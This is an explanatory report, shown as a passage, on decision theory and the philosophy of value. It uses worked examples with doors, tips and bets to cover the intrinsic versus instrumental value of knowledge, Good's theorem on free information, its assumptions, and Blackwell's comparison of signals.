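# Is Knowledge Valuable in Itself or as a Means? How the Answer Depends on the Utility Function

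## What it means to value knowledge for itself or as a means

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, and the philosophy of value both ask why an agent (a person, a firm, a machine, or anything else that makes choices) should want to know things. One common answer is that knowledge helps the agent get something else it wants. Another is that the agent wants knowledge for its own sake. When an agent's preferences are stated exactly, those preferences and the choices open to the agent determine which answer is right, and sometimes both are.

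A gambler at a fair who is betting on whether a jar of sand holds more than a million grains values the answer as a means to winning. A reader who sees the jar in a magazine and will never bet on it, but is curious, values the answer for itself. A curious gambler, who wants to win the bet but would still want the answer if the betting stall closed, values it in both ways. In Book II of *The Republic*, Plato placed knowledge with sight and health among the goods that people desire both in themselves and for their results. *Epistemic Goals and Values* (Grimm, 2008) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who traced the human interest in information to curiosity and practical concerns. People are fascinated by the extinction of the dinosaurs even though its cause will never affect their lives, and the same people ask a doctor for a diagnosis for practical reasons.

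### Outcomes, utilities and credences

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The gambler's utility is the number of pounds he ends up ahead, so winning a £10 bet has utility 10 and losing it has utility −10. The reader's utility is the number of pounds she ends up ahead, plus 5 if she ends up knowing whether the jar holds more than a million grains. The curious gambler has the same utility function as the reader and differs from her only in having a bet to make.

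A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A signal is anything an agent observes that can change its credences, such as a label on the jar, a remark from the stallholder, or a full count. A signal is free if observing it takes no money, time or other resources. The agent's credence before observing the signal is the prior, and its credence afterward is the posterior.

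Expected utility joins the two kinds of number. For each act, multiply the utility of every outcome the act might have by the probability of that outcome, then add up. If the gambler's credence that the jar holds more than a million grains is 0.6, and he can win or lose £10 on it, then:

- betting on "more" has expected utility 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2;
- betting on "not more" has expected utility 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2;
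- walking away has expected utility 0.

So he bets on "more". His choice depends only on how the options compare, so doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, would not change it. The value of seeing the count before he bets is what he would gain on average by doing so, which must be calculated separately.

### Knowledge, true belief, credence and information

Knowledge, as most philosophers use the word, requires a true belief that rests on good grounds and is not true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* describes Steve, who believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because their pinstriped uniforms look sharp, and Yolanda, who believes the same thing because she has studied the team's statistics. Both beliefs are true, but only Yolanda has knowledge.

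An accurate credence is close to 1 when the claim is true and close to 0 when it is false. Accuracy comes in degrees, whereas a belief is either true or false. Information is what a signal supplies. A stranger's remark that the jar looks very full might raise the gambler's credence from 0.6 to 0.7. The remark gives him information, but we wouldn't say he now knows the answer.

Decision theory mostly models credences and information. The agent usually starts with a prior, observes a signal, updates to a posterior and then chooses. People often restate the results as results about knowledge, but this loses three things.

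The model leaves out the grounds for a belief. If Steve and Yolanda have the same credence and face the same bets, the model assigns them the same expected utility, and Steve would do as well as Yolanda at betting. (The question of why knowledge should still seem better than a lucky true belief is called the Meno problem, after another of Plato's dialogues.) The model also lacks knowledge's guarantee of truth, because a signal can raise someone's credence in a falsehood. If the stranger misjudged the jar, his remark moved the gambler's credence in the wrong direction. Theorems about the value of information concern averages over the signals an agent might receive, usually calculated from the agent's own prior, so they don't guarantee that each signal will help. Finally, the model has no threshold at which a credence becomes knowledge. The gambler switches his bet when his credence crosses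 0.5, and whether he "knows" at 0.95 makes no difference to what he does.

Some of this comes from how people usually build the models, not from a limit of the mathematics. An outcome can include how a belief came about. A reader who doesn't value a lucky guess could have a utility function that adds the 5 only when her belief rests on a count. Few models include such detail, so a theorem about free signals can be applied to her case only after someone has checked that leaving the detail out doesn't invalidate it. In the numerical examples here, "knowing" means having a credence of 1, or very near it, in the true answer.

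### Two distinctions in value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) traces the idea of intrinsic value to chains of explanation like this one: helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. At some point the answer is that the thing "just is" good. That thing is good for its own sake, and it explains the goodness of everything before it in the chain. Extrinsic value is value that a thing has because of its relation to something else of value. It is instrumental when the first thing is a means to the second.

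Many writers use "extrinsic" and "instrumental" interchangeably, but the encyclopedia gives a counterexample. When a medical test indicates that a patient is healthy, the result is good, but it is not a means to health because it does nothing to bring health about. People often welcome a piece of knowledge in this way, as good news, and then they are glad about the fact rather than about knowing it.

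Korsgaard (1983) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* that philosophers had merged two distinctions into a single contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value. The first is whether a thing's goodness comes from the thing itself (intrinsic) or from some other source (extrinsic). The second is whether people value the thing for its own sake, as an end, or for the sake of something else, as a means. People can therefore value something as an end even if its goodness is extrinsic. One of Korsgaard's examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which someone may prize for its own sake although its goodness depends on the part it plays in a kitchen and a life. In a discussion of this passage on the ancient philosophy blog Dissoi Blogoi (*Distinguished Distinctions*, 2007), Eric Brown attributes a similar view to the Stoics, for whom health is worth having as an end although its value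 is conditional.

The curious reader wants the answer for its own sake, and she wants it because the question intrigues her, which is a relation between the question and her. Someone who recognises only the contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value will reason that the value of her knowing depends on her interest, so it is not intrinsic and must be instrumental, and she must therefore want the answer as a means to satisfying her curiosity. The mistake is to infer that value is instrumental because it is not intrinsic. Korsgaard warned of the same mistake about pleasure, where it makes anything that is good because it is pleasant look like a mere means to pleasure.

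Korsgaard's scheme has needed repairs. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He values it neither as an end nor for its effects, so his attitude fits neither of Korsgaard's categories, "end" and "means". Langton adds that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone valued it. On the amended scheme, instrumental value is one kind of extrinsic value, and valuing something instrumentally is one way of valuing it extrinsically. Likewise, a fact can be useful to an agent who has no idea that it would be.

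The notion of a "source" of value also raises a difficulty for any account built on utility functions. If knowledge is valuable to the reader only because her utility function rewards it, its value seems to come from her preferences and so to be extrinsic. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) answer by separating the features that make a thing good from whatever makes those features count. They compare this to chess, where a move is legal because of features of the move and the position, but human convention makes those features decisive. Similarly, knowing may count for something because of the reader's preferences, but what she prefers is knowing, not the satisfaction of a preference.

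The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the traditional terms are worth keeping if writers define them. In this report, intrinsic value is the value a thing has for an agent for its own sake, whatever the source of that value. Extrinsic value is the value a thing has for an agent because of its relation to something else the agent values. The main kind of extrinsic value is instrumental value, or value as a means. Writers on internet forums call whatever has intrinsic value a "terminal value". *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, follows that usage but also gives "extrinsic" as another name for "instrumental", which excludes extrinsic value that isn't instrumental, such as that of the wedding ring or the medical result.

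### Utility belongs to outcomes, expected utility to actions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* distinguishes ends from means much as one might define data types in a programming language. The scheme has four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function from outcomes to numbers, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. In the essay's example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. She lives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so the expected utility of giving penicillin is 0.9 and that of withholding it is 0.3.

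The 1 is the utility of an outcome, and the 0.9 is the expected utility of an action. If the man becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, the expected utility of the injection falls sharply, but the utility of his sister's living stays at 1. According to Yudkowsky, instrumental values are found in the conditional probabilities, so they shift with every change in beliefs about what leads to what. Intrinsic values stay the same through those changes because they are part of the utility function.

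Strictly, the four-part scheme contains no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear once the model includes chains of causes. If an intermediate state reliably leads to something the agent wants, the agent can save effort by aiming at that state. Yudkowsky treats this as a planning shortcut, which the agent should drop when the state no longer leads to what it wants. For example, someone who needs to get into a car does not tear the door off with a steam shovel. By the same reasoning, a gambler who always buys tips should stop when they can no longer affect his bets.

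The scheme separates two questions about knowledge that are easy to confuse in English. "What is it worth to find out?" is about the expected utility of an action, such as paying for a look at the count. "What is it worth to know?" is about the utility of an outcome in which the agent has the answer. Answering the first question does not answer the second. For example, the gambler and the reader might each pay £3 for a look despite having different utility functions. He would pay because the answer will improve his bet, and she would pay because having the answer adds 5 to her utility.

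Something valued for its own sake can still be outweighed. Yudkowsky considers a case in which saving the sister would lead to a black hole swallowing the Earth. The man would let her die even though he values her life for its own sake, because the outcome in which she survives also includes the black hole. Similarly, the reader would refuse to pay £6 for an answer when knowing it is worth 5 units to her, but she would still value knowing it for itself.

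### Holding everything else fixed

The scheme lets us test how an agent values knowledge by varying only what the agent knows and holding everything else in the outcome fixed. If the agent's utility changes, knowledge has intrinsic value for that agent, positive or negative depending on the direction of the change. If utility never changes, any value knowledge has for the agent is extrinsic.

Let an outcome be a pair (w, k), where k is 1 if the agent knows the answer and 0 if not, and w covers everything else. Let m(w) be the money gained. The gambler's utility function is U(w, k) = m(w), and the reader's is U(w, k) = m(w) + 5k. If each gains £10, changing k from 0 to 1 leaves his utility at 10 and raises hers from 10 to 15. Hers is a simple case of belief-dependent utility, a utility function whose outcomes include the agent's own credences as well as the state of the outside world.

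A utility function covers outcomes that never happen, so it covers the one in which the gambler is £10 up and still ignorant, even though he may never face it in practice because the payout would tell him the answer. We can also suppose that he got the money some other way.

The test for whether knowledge has value in itself depends only on the utility function. Whether knowledge also has instrumental value depends on what the agent can do with it. There are four cases, since knowledge can have both kinds of value, only the first, only the second, or neither.

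| | A bet on the count is open | No bet is open |
|---|---|---|
| Utility counts money only | Instrumental value only (the gambler) | No value (an incurious passer-by) |
| Utility counts money and knowing | Both kinds of value (the curious gambler) | Intrinsic value only (the reader) |

When epistemologists bring up sand, they usually have the passer-by in mind. Kelp and Simion (2017), in *Commodious Knowledge*, cite the number of grains in a jar brought home from a holiday as a popular example of knowledge with no instrumental value. The example works for most people, but it fails for anyone with an open bet on the number.

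"Everything else" has to include the agent's feelings. Suppose a woman's utility function adds 5 for the sense of having settled the question. Finding out the answer normally gives her that sense, so her utility would rise with knowledge in a comparison that didn't hold her feelings fixed. A better comparison uses two outcomes in which the jar holds more than a million grains and she is fully certain and equally content. In one she believes there are more than a million, and in the other she believes there are not. Her utility is the same in both, so she values knowledge only as a means to the feeling, whereas the reader's utility differs by 5. Yudkowsky puts a similar question to the philosopher who says that people care only about their own states of mind, since such people would have to be indifferent between any two futures in which they felt and thought the same. If we likewise hold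 the patient's health fixed in the medical example, any gladness that remains is about knowing the result.

G. E. Moore proposed an older, related test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, which asks which things would be good if they existed in absolute isolation. Removing everything else is riskier than holding it fixed because, by Moore's own principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose someone likes to learn the murderer's name on the last page of a novel and hates to learn it on the tenth. Knowing the name without the novel is worth nothing to her, but with the rest of the outcome in place, it has positive value on the last page and negative value on the tenth. The test that holds everything else fixed therefore needs to be run against more than one background, since a null result against one of them proves little.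 It also requires a utility function, and nobody has written one down for people.

A positive result also doesn't show why an agent's utility function rewards knowing. *Why Truth?*, another essay by Yudkowsky, points out that someone can value truth for itself for moral reasons as well as out of curiosity.

### Valuable to this agent, or to any agent

So far, this section has discussed only value to a particular agent. The 5 in the reader's utility function is a fact about the reader. The gambler's function has no such term, and leaving it out is not an error in arithmetic or logic. Someone who says the gambler is still missing something good is making a different claim, that knowledge is valuable whoever the agent is. Inspecting his utility function can't confirm or refute that claim.

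Philosophers mark the difference in several ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts subjective value, which consists in satisfying people's desires, with objective value, which does not depend on anyone's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a villain's good health may be good for him but morally bad. Korsgaard (2025), in *The Natural History of the Good*, distinguishes what is just plain good from what is good for someone, and argues that what is good for someone has priority. What is good for someone can differ from what has utility for them, since people can want what harms them.

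The phrase "whoever the agent is" has two possible meanings. It might mean that every agent has a use for knowledge, whatever its utility function. That is a universal claim about instrumental value, and we can examine it mathematically. It might instead mean that knowledge is good even where it serves nothing the agent wants. No theorem about expected utility can establish that, and neither can a widespread desire for knowledge. William Alston, in a passage that Grimm (2009) quotes in *Epistemic Normativity*, supports the intrinsic value of knowledge with Aristotle's remark that all men by nature desire to know. If Aristotle was right, all human beings have the reader's extra term in their utility functions, but this gives an agent without that term no reason to want to know the number of grains in the jar.

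## How knowledge gets its value as a means

A prize is behind one of two doors. An agent may open one door, and it keeps the prize if it is there. Winning has utility 10 and losing has utility 0, however much the agent knows, so knowledge has no intrinsic value for it. Its credence that the prize is behind the left door is 0.6. Knowing more can still be valuable as a means, because the agent might then open a different door.

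### Two doors and a tip

Without further information, the agent opens the left door, because its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6, against 4 for the right door. If the agent learned where the prize was before choosing, it would be sure of 10. The value of information is the agent's expected utility when it observes a signal before choosing, minus its expected utility when it chooses without the signal. Full knowledge is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4.

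All of that 4 comes from the chance that learning where the prize is will change which door the agent opens. If the agent learns that the prize is on the left, it opens the door it was going to open anyway. If it learns that the prize is on the right, it switches doors and wins 10 that it would have missed. The agent gives the second case a probability of 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

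Few signals settle a question. Suppose a stagehand offers a free tip and names the correct door 80% of the time, wherever the prize is. He will say "left" with probability (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.56. The agent updates by conditionalisation, which means that its new credence in a claim is its earlier credence in that claim conditional on observing the signal. If he says "left", its credence in the left door rises to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86. If he says "right", it falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.27. Either way, the agent does best to open the door he named. It then wins 80% of the time, so its expected utility is 8 and the tip is worth 2.

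Now suppose the stagehand is correct only 60% of the time. If he says "left", the agent's credence in the left door rises to about 0.69. If he says "right", it falls to 0.5, and the two doors are equally good choices. The agent therefore can't do better than opening the left door whatever he says. Its expected utility is 6 with or without the tip, so the tip is worth 0 even though it always changes the agent's credences.

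Counting only the cases in which the tip makes a difference gives the same answers. Following the tip helps when the prize is on the right and the stagehand says "right", and it hurts when the prize is on the left and he says "right". At 80% accuracy, those cases have probabilities 0.32 and 0.12, so the tip's value is (0.32 − 0.12) × 10 = 2. At 60% accuracy, both probabilities are 0.24, so the gains and losses cancel.

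A tip of this kind is worth having only if the stagehand is more reliable than the agent's own best guess. The same tip therefore has different values for agents who want the same prize but start with different credences:

| Credence in the left door | Tip correct 60% of the time | Tip correct 80% of the time | Tip always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

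These values are in units of utility. What an agent would pay in money also depends on its attitude to risk.

### Good's theorem

None of the values in the table is negative. *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, proves that under certain assumptions free information never has negative value. The table below presents the case of the 80% tip in the layout that *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) uses to explain the proof. Each cell gives the expected utility of an act after one of the two tips.

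| | Stagehand says "left" (probability 0.56) | Stagehand says "right" (probability 0.44) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 8.57 | 2.73 | 6 |
| Open the right door | 1.43 | 7.27 | 4 |
| Best act in each column | 8.57 | 7.27 | 8 |

An agent that chooses without the tip has to pick one row and take its average, while an agent that waits for the tip can pick the best cell in each column. In the general proof, P(s) is the prior credence in state s, P(e) is the probability of signal e, P(s|e) is the posterior credence in s after e, and u(a, s) is the utility of act a in state s.

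1. For an agent that chooses now, act a has expected utility Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).
2. After signal e, the same act has expected utility Σₛ P(s|e) u(a, s). Call this EU(a|e). It is the number in one cell of the table.
3. The laws of probability make the prior an average of the posteriors: P(s) = Σₑ P(e) P(s|e). Substituting this into step 1 gives Σₑ P(e) EU(a|e). An act's expected utility now is therefore the weighted average of the cells in its row.
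4. An agent that chooses now takes the row with the highest average, so it gets maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a|e). This is the maximum of the averages.
5. An agent that waits for the signal takes the best cell in each column, so it expects Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a|e). This is the average of the maxima.
6. Let a* be the best act for an agent that chooses now. In every column the best cell is at least as high as the cell for a*. Averaging over the columns, the average of the maxima is at least the average for a*, which is the maximum of the averages.

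The two sides are equal when a* is among the best acts after every signal with positive probability. Otherwise the agent that waits does strictly better. It can always ignore the signal and do what it would have done anyway, so having the signal can't lower its expected utility. In the table, the average of the maxima is 8 and the maximum of the averages is 6. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz 2021) states the inequality in step 6 of the proof the wrong way round.

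The proof holds whatever the agent wants. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, illustrates this with a hiker who must decide today whether to pack an umbrella for tomorrow. Carrying it has utility 3 in rain and −1 in dry weather, leaving it at home has utility 0, and the chance of rain is 0.2, so the hiker does best to leave it. If the barometer falls, the chance of rain becomes 0.95 and carrying the umbrella has expected utility 2.8. If it doesn't fall, the chance is 0.15 and the hiker should still leave the umbrella at home. These figures imply that the barometer falls one time in sixteen, so reading it is worth 2.8 ÷ 16 = 0.175. Schurz points out that the theorem would still hold if a dictator punished people for carrying umbrellas in the rain. The hiker would then use the barometer to decide when to leave the umbrella at home.

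If the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent never expects to lose by accepting a free signal, whatever its utility function. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will gain anything, and the agent with the 60% tip doesn't.

The theorem is about averages, so a particular signal can still do harm. With probability 0.12, the agent follows the 80% tip away from a door that had the prize behind it. Bradley and Steele describe a different kind of disappointment. A fair coin selects one of two urns, one holding only black marbles and the other only white, and a marble is drawn from the selected urn. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so its expected utility is 1. Learning which urn was selected raises the expected utility of the decision to 1.5. Someone who learns that it is the white urn declines the bet, and their expected utility falls from 1 to 0. This is bad news, but learning it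 did no harm, since they would otherwise have bet and lost 1.

The agent's prior might also be badly wrong. If it believes a stagehand is right 80% of the time, but he is right only 20% of the time, it will follow his tips expecting an average payoff of 8 but will get an average of 2.

### Why Good wanted a proof

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957, as *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts. Ayer was criticizing the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Both are correct, because each follows from its own evidence. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence. Good answered that a bettor who uses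 it has an expected utility at least as high as one who uses the other. This reason is practical because it concerns what the bettor can win.

Ayer asked about using evidence that one already has, whereas Good's theorem is about acquiring more. Good treated consulting one's own records as another free observation. Graves (1989) separated the two cases and made the order of events explicit in the proof. Bradley and Steele think that Good conflated two rules, one about basing beliefs on all of one's evidence and the other about seeking new evidence. In their view, his theorem supports only the second rule, which is the one that matters for the value of finding out.

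Others had reached the result earlier. The statistician L. J. Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good's proof uses Savage's decision theory. Torsell also names Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a related argument in 1931. She compared two bettors facing the same series of gambles and showed that the one with a more detailed description of each event has total expected gains at least as large as the other's. Her argument covers a special series of bets, whereas Good's covers any choice among a finite set of acts.

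### What the proof assumes

The most important assumption is that learning leaves the utility of each act in each state unchanged. The proof relies on this when it uses the same u(a, s) for the agent that chooses now and the agent that waits. The assumption holds for the agent at the doors, because winning is worth 10 to it whether or not it knew where the prize was. It fails for a curious agent that gains utility just from knowing, and for someone who loses utility when a friend reveals the end of a novel or the details of a surprise party. Bradley and Steele say that the information in the novel and party cases isn't really free, because it directly changes the utility of the outcomes. The assumption therefore sets aside any value that knowledge has in itself, leaving only its value as a means.

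The proof makes several other assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, brings out most of them.

- The agent's choice has no bearing on which state is actual. Opening the left door doesn't move the prize, and choosing to open it is not evidence about where the prize is. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this act-state independence.
- Observing the signal doesn't change the state or the available acts. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to use it, he is sure that it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.
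- The whole process of getting information is free. An agent that could always postpone its choice to collect one more free signal might never open a door, and then it would win nothing.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst act.
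- Exactly one of the possible signals will occur, and each signal includes everything the agent learns from it. Schwarz argues that this is never quite true in realistic cases, because someone who learns an answer also learns that they now know it.
- The agent has a single, exact credence in each claim. Bradley and Steele show that the theorem doesn't carry over straightforwardly to agents whose beliefs are sets of probabilities.

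When there are infinitely many possibilities, the agent's prior must also be proper (its probabilities sum to 1) and countably additive (the usual rule for adding the probabilities of separate possibilities also holds for an infinite list of them). If any of the assumptions fails, free information may have negative value.

### The shape of the value function

A second proof uses the agent's value function, which gives the highest expected utility the agent can reach given its credences. Let p be its credence in the left door. Opening the left door has expected utility 10p, and opening the right door has expected utility 10(1 − p). The agent opens the door with the higher expected utility, so its value function is V(p) = 10·max(p, 1−p).

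Plotted against p, the function is V-shaped. Its value is 10 at p = 0, where the agent is certain that the prize is on the right. It falls linearly to 5 at p = 0.5, where the agent considers both sides equally likely, and rises linearly to 10 at p = 1, where the agent is certain that the prize is on the left.

This shape is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. We can find the value of a signal with two possible results by marking the two posteriors on the graph and joining them with a straight line. The posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior. For the 80% tip, this average is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6. The height of the line at the prior is therefore the agent's expected utility with the signal, and the height of the graph there is the agent's expected utility without the signal. The difference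 between these heights is the value of the signal.

- With full knowledge, the posteriors are 0 and 1, the line is level at 10, and the gap at 0.6 is 4.
- With the 80% tip, the line runs from a height of 7.27 at p = 0.27 to 8.57 at p = 0.86. It passes 0.6 at a height of 8, so the gap is 2.
- With the 60% tip, the posteriors are 0.5 and 0.69. Both are on the right arm of the V, so the line lies along the arm and there is no gap.

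The value function is convex in any such decision problem, not just the one with two doors. The expected utility of a single act, plotted against the agent's credence, is a straight line (or a flat plane, if there are more than two states). The value function is the upper edge of all these lines. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) describes it as a supremum of linear functions. Such a function can bend only upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Since the prior is the average of the posteriors, the average of V over the posteriors is at least V at the prior, which is Good's theorem.

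Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had drawn this picture in the 1920s. His two manuscript pages were published decades after his death as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey's agent adjusts quantities that can take any value, as a cook adjusts the heat, instead of choosing between two doors. Its best act shifts a little with every change in credence, so its value function curves upwards everywhere, with no straight sections. Ramsey concluded that the gain from evidence is positive unless the evidence is irrelevant. This depends on having finely adjustable options, since the 60% tip is relevant to where the prize is but worth nothing to the agent choosing between doors.

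### Learning without a definite observation

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns some definite fact, such as that the stagehand said "left". But an agent that glimpses something through a keyhole in bad light might become more confident without learning any fact it could put into words. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed a rule, which he called probability kinematics, for updating on such uncertain evidence, and Graves showed that the theorem also holds for agents who follow it.

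Skyrms generalised the result further by showing that it holds however the learning happens, as long as the agent meets a condition that Skyrms calls M. An agent meets M if its current credence in a claim, on the supposition that its later credence will be r, is also r. Such an agent trusts its future self's credences, and its current credence is the average of the credences it might end up with. Because the value function is convex, its average over those later credences is at least its value at the current credence. Suppose the glimpse is equally likely to leave the agent's credence in the left door at 0.8 or 0.4, which average to its current credence of 0.6. The value function is 8 at 0.8 and 6 at 0.4, so the agent expects 7 with the glimpse and 6 without it, and the glimpse is worth 1.

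Condition M separates learning from other ways of changing one's mind. For example, Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he doesn't regard that future belief as evidence that they are. The condition therefore fails, and he is right to avoid the song.

### When knowledge is worth nothing as a means

People often say that information has value only if it can affect what someone does. De Lara and Gossner (2019) make this precise in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They define the "confidence set" as the credences at which every act that is best at the agent's prior would still be best. They prove that a signal has zero value if the agent's posterior is certain to stay inside this set, and positive value otherwise.

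For the agent at the doors, the confidence set is every credence in the left door from 0.5 to 1. The 60% tip can move the agent's credence only to 0.5 or 0.69, which are both in the set, but the 80% tip can move it to 0.27, which is outside.

Including the endpoint 0.5 matters because a tip can affect a decision without improving it. An agent that has heard "right" from the 60% stagehand is indifferent between the doors, so it might open the right one, but it expects to do no better by switching. So Skyrms goes too far in saying that information has strictly positive value if there is any probability that it will affect the decision. Information has strictly positive value exactly when it might make another choice better than the original one.

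De Lara and Gossner also give an example with a safe option. There are two states and three acts. The first act yields 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, the safe act yields 2 in both, and the third act yields nothing in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. The safe act is best whenever the probability of state 2 is between 1/3 and 4/5, so an agent that starts with a probability of 1/2 gains nothing from a signal that moves it to 0.4 or 0.6. A signal that is equally likely to move it to 0.2 or 0.8 is worth 0.2, because at 0.2 the agent switches to the first act and expects 2.4 instead of 2. Full knowledge of the state is worth 0.75.

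In some situations no signal can take the agent outside the confidence set, so even full knowledge has no value as a means:

- The agent has only one option. If the right door is locked and the agent must open the left, it gets 6 on average whatever it knows.
- One option is best in every state. If the agent has a free master key that opens both doors, it wins 10 without knowing where the prize is.
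- The agent is indifferent to every outcome. If it doesn't care about the prize, its value function is flat and no door is better than another.

An agent that wants the prize but can't decide between the doors is very different from one that doesn't care about the prize. The undecided agent has a credence of 0.5 and a confidence set that contains only 0.5, so any signal that moves its credence has value. If a signal is equally likely to raise or lower its credence by 0.01, the agent gains 0.1, while an agent that starts at 0.6 gains nothing from the same movement.

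De Lara and Gossner use insurance to show how the value of a little information depends on the situation. Suppose a homeowner can find out whether a loss is slightly more or less likely than she thought. If her estimate is well below the point at which insurance becomes worth buying, the information is worth nothing, because she won't buy insurance either way. If she is exactly at that point, the information's value is proportional to the change in probability. If she already has insurance and can adjust the amount, the value is proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change cuts the value to a quarter. In this last case, she is like Ramsey's agent, for whom every relevant signal is worth something, though a small one may be worth very little.

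A fact can matter a lot to an agent without being useful to know. Suppose the prize might be worth 10 or 1,000, and its size has nothing to do with which door it is behind. The agent cares a great deal about the size, but it will open the left door either way, so learning the size has no value as a means.

Whether a signal has zero value also depends on the agent's choices. Suppose someone offers the agent at the doors an additional bet that wins 10 if the prize is on the left and loses 20 if it is on the right. With a credence of 0.6, the agent would decline, since the bet's expected utility is −2. If the 60% stagehand says "left", the agent's credence rises to 0.69 and the bet's expected utility to about 0.77. He says "left" with probability 0.52, so the tip that was worthless for choosing a door is now worth 0.4. When an agent faces two separate choices and its utilities from them add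 up, a signal's total value is the sum of its values for each choice. Neither value can be negative, so facing another choice never makes a signal less useful. An agent that expects to face more choices later therefore has a reason to learn a fact it has no present use for.

### Comparing one signal with another

Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one signal is better than another for every agent. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) developed an approach that he credited to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the results to signals with infinitely many possible values.

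One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the state. For example, someone could turn the 80% tip into the 60% tip by rolling a die and reversing the stagehand's tip if it lands on 1 or 2. The result would be correct with probability (0.8 × 2/3) + (0.2 × 1/3) = 0.6. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states Blackwell's theorem, under which three conditions are equivalent: the worse signal is a garbling of the better one, an agent with the better signal can carry out any strategy that the worse one allows, and every agent that maximises expected utility likes the better signal at least as much, whatever its prior and utility function.

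Garbling leads to the other two conditions because an agent with the better signal can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with the worse signal, so it can do at least as well. The other direction is harder to prove. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, to show that if the second signal is not a garbling of the first, an agent would do better with the second in some decision problem.

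The theorem can also be seen on the graph of the value function. More informative signals spread the posteriors further apart, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. The posteriors are 0.27 and 0.86 with the 80% tip, and 0.5 and 0.69 with the 60% tip. On a convex graph, the line joining the wider pair is at least as high at the prior as the line joining the narrower pair. Good's theorem is a special case. A signal that is always blank is a garbling of every signal, so every signal is at least as good as no signal.

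Blackwell's ordering is only partial. For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants and what it can do. Suppose stagehand A always says "left" when the prize is on the left, and says "left" half the time when it is on the right, so his "right" is conclusive. Stagehand B always says "right" when the prize is on the right, and says "right" half the time when it is on the left, so his "left" is conclusive. For the agent choosing a door, A's tip is worth 2 and B's is worth 1. Now suppose an agent with the same prior can only accept or decline a bet that wins 10 if the prize is on the left and loses 40 if it is on the right. It should accept only if its credence in the left door is above 0.8. A's tip can raise that credence only to 0.75, so it is worth nothing, while B's tip makes the agent certain of the left door 30% of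 the time and is worth 3.

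## When free knowledge leaves an agent worse off

When one of the assumptions of Good's theorem fails, an agent that is indifferent to knowledge for its own sake can have good reason to turn down a free signal. It refuses because it expects the signal to leave it with less of something it wants, though the refusal may look like a preference for ignorance.

### When another player knows that the agent knows

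Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, takes an example from Martin Osborne's textbook on game theory. Two players each choose a move without seeing the other's. The world is in one of two states, and both players give each state a probability of 0.5. Each cell of the table gives Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's. (Osborne leaves one quantity in the payoffs variable. The figures here set it at 0.1.)

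| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Middle | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 plays Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, Player 1 plays Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Player 1 plays Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Player 1 plays Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

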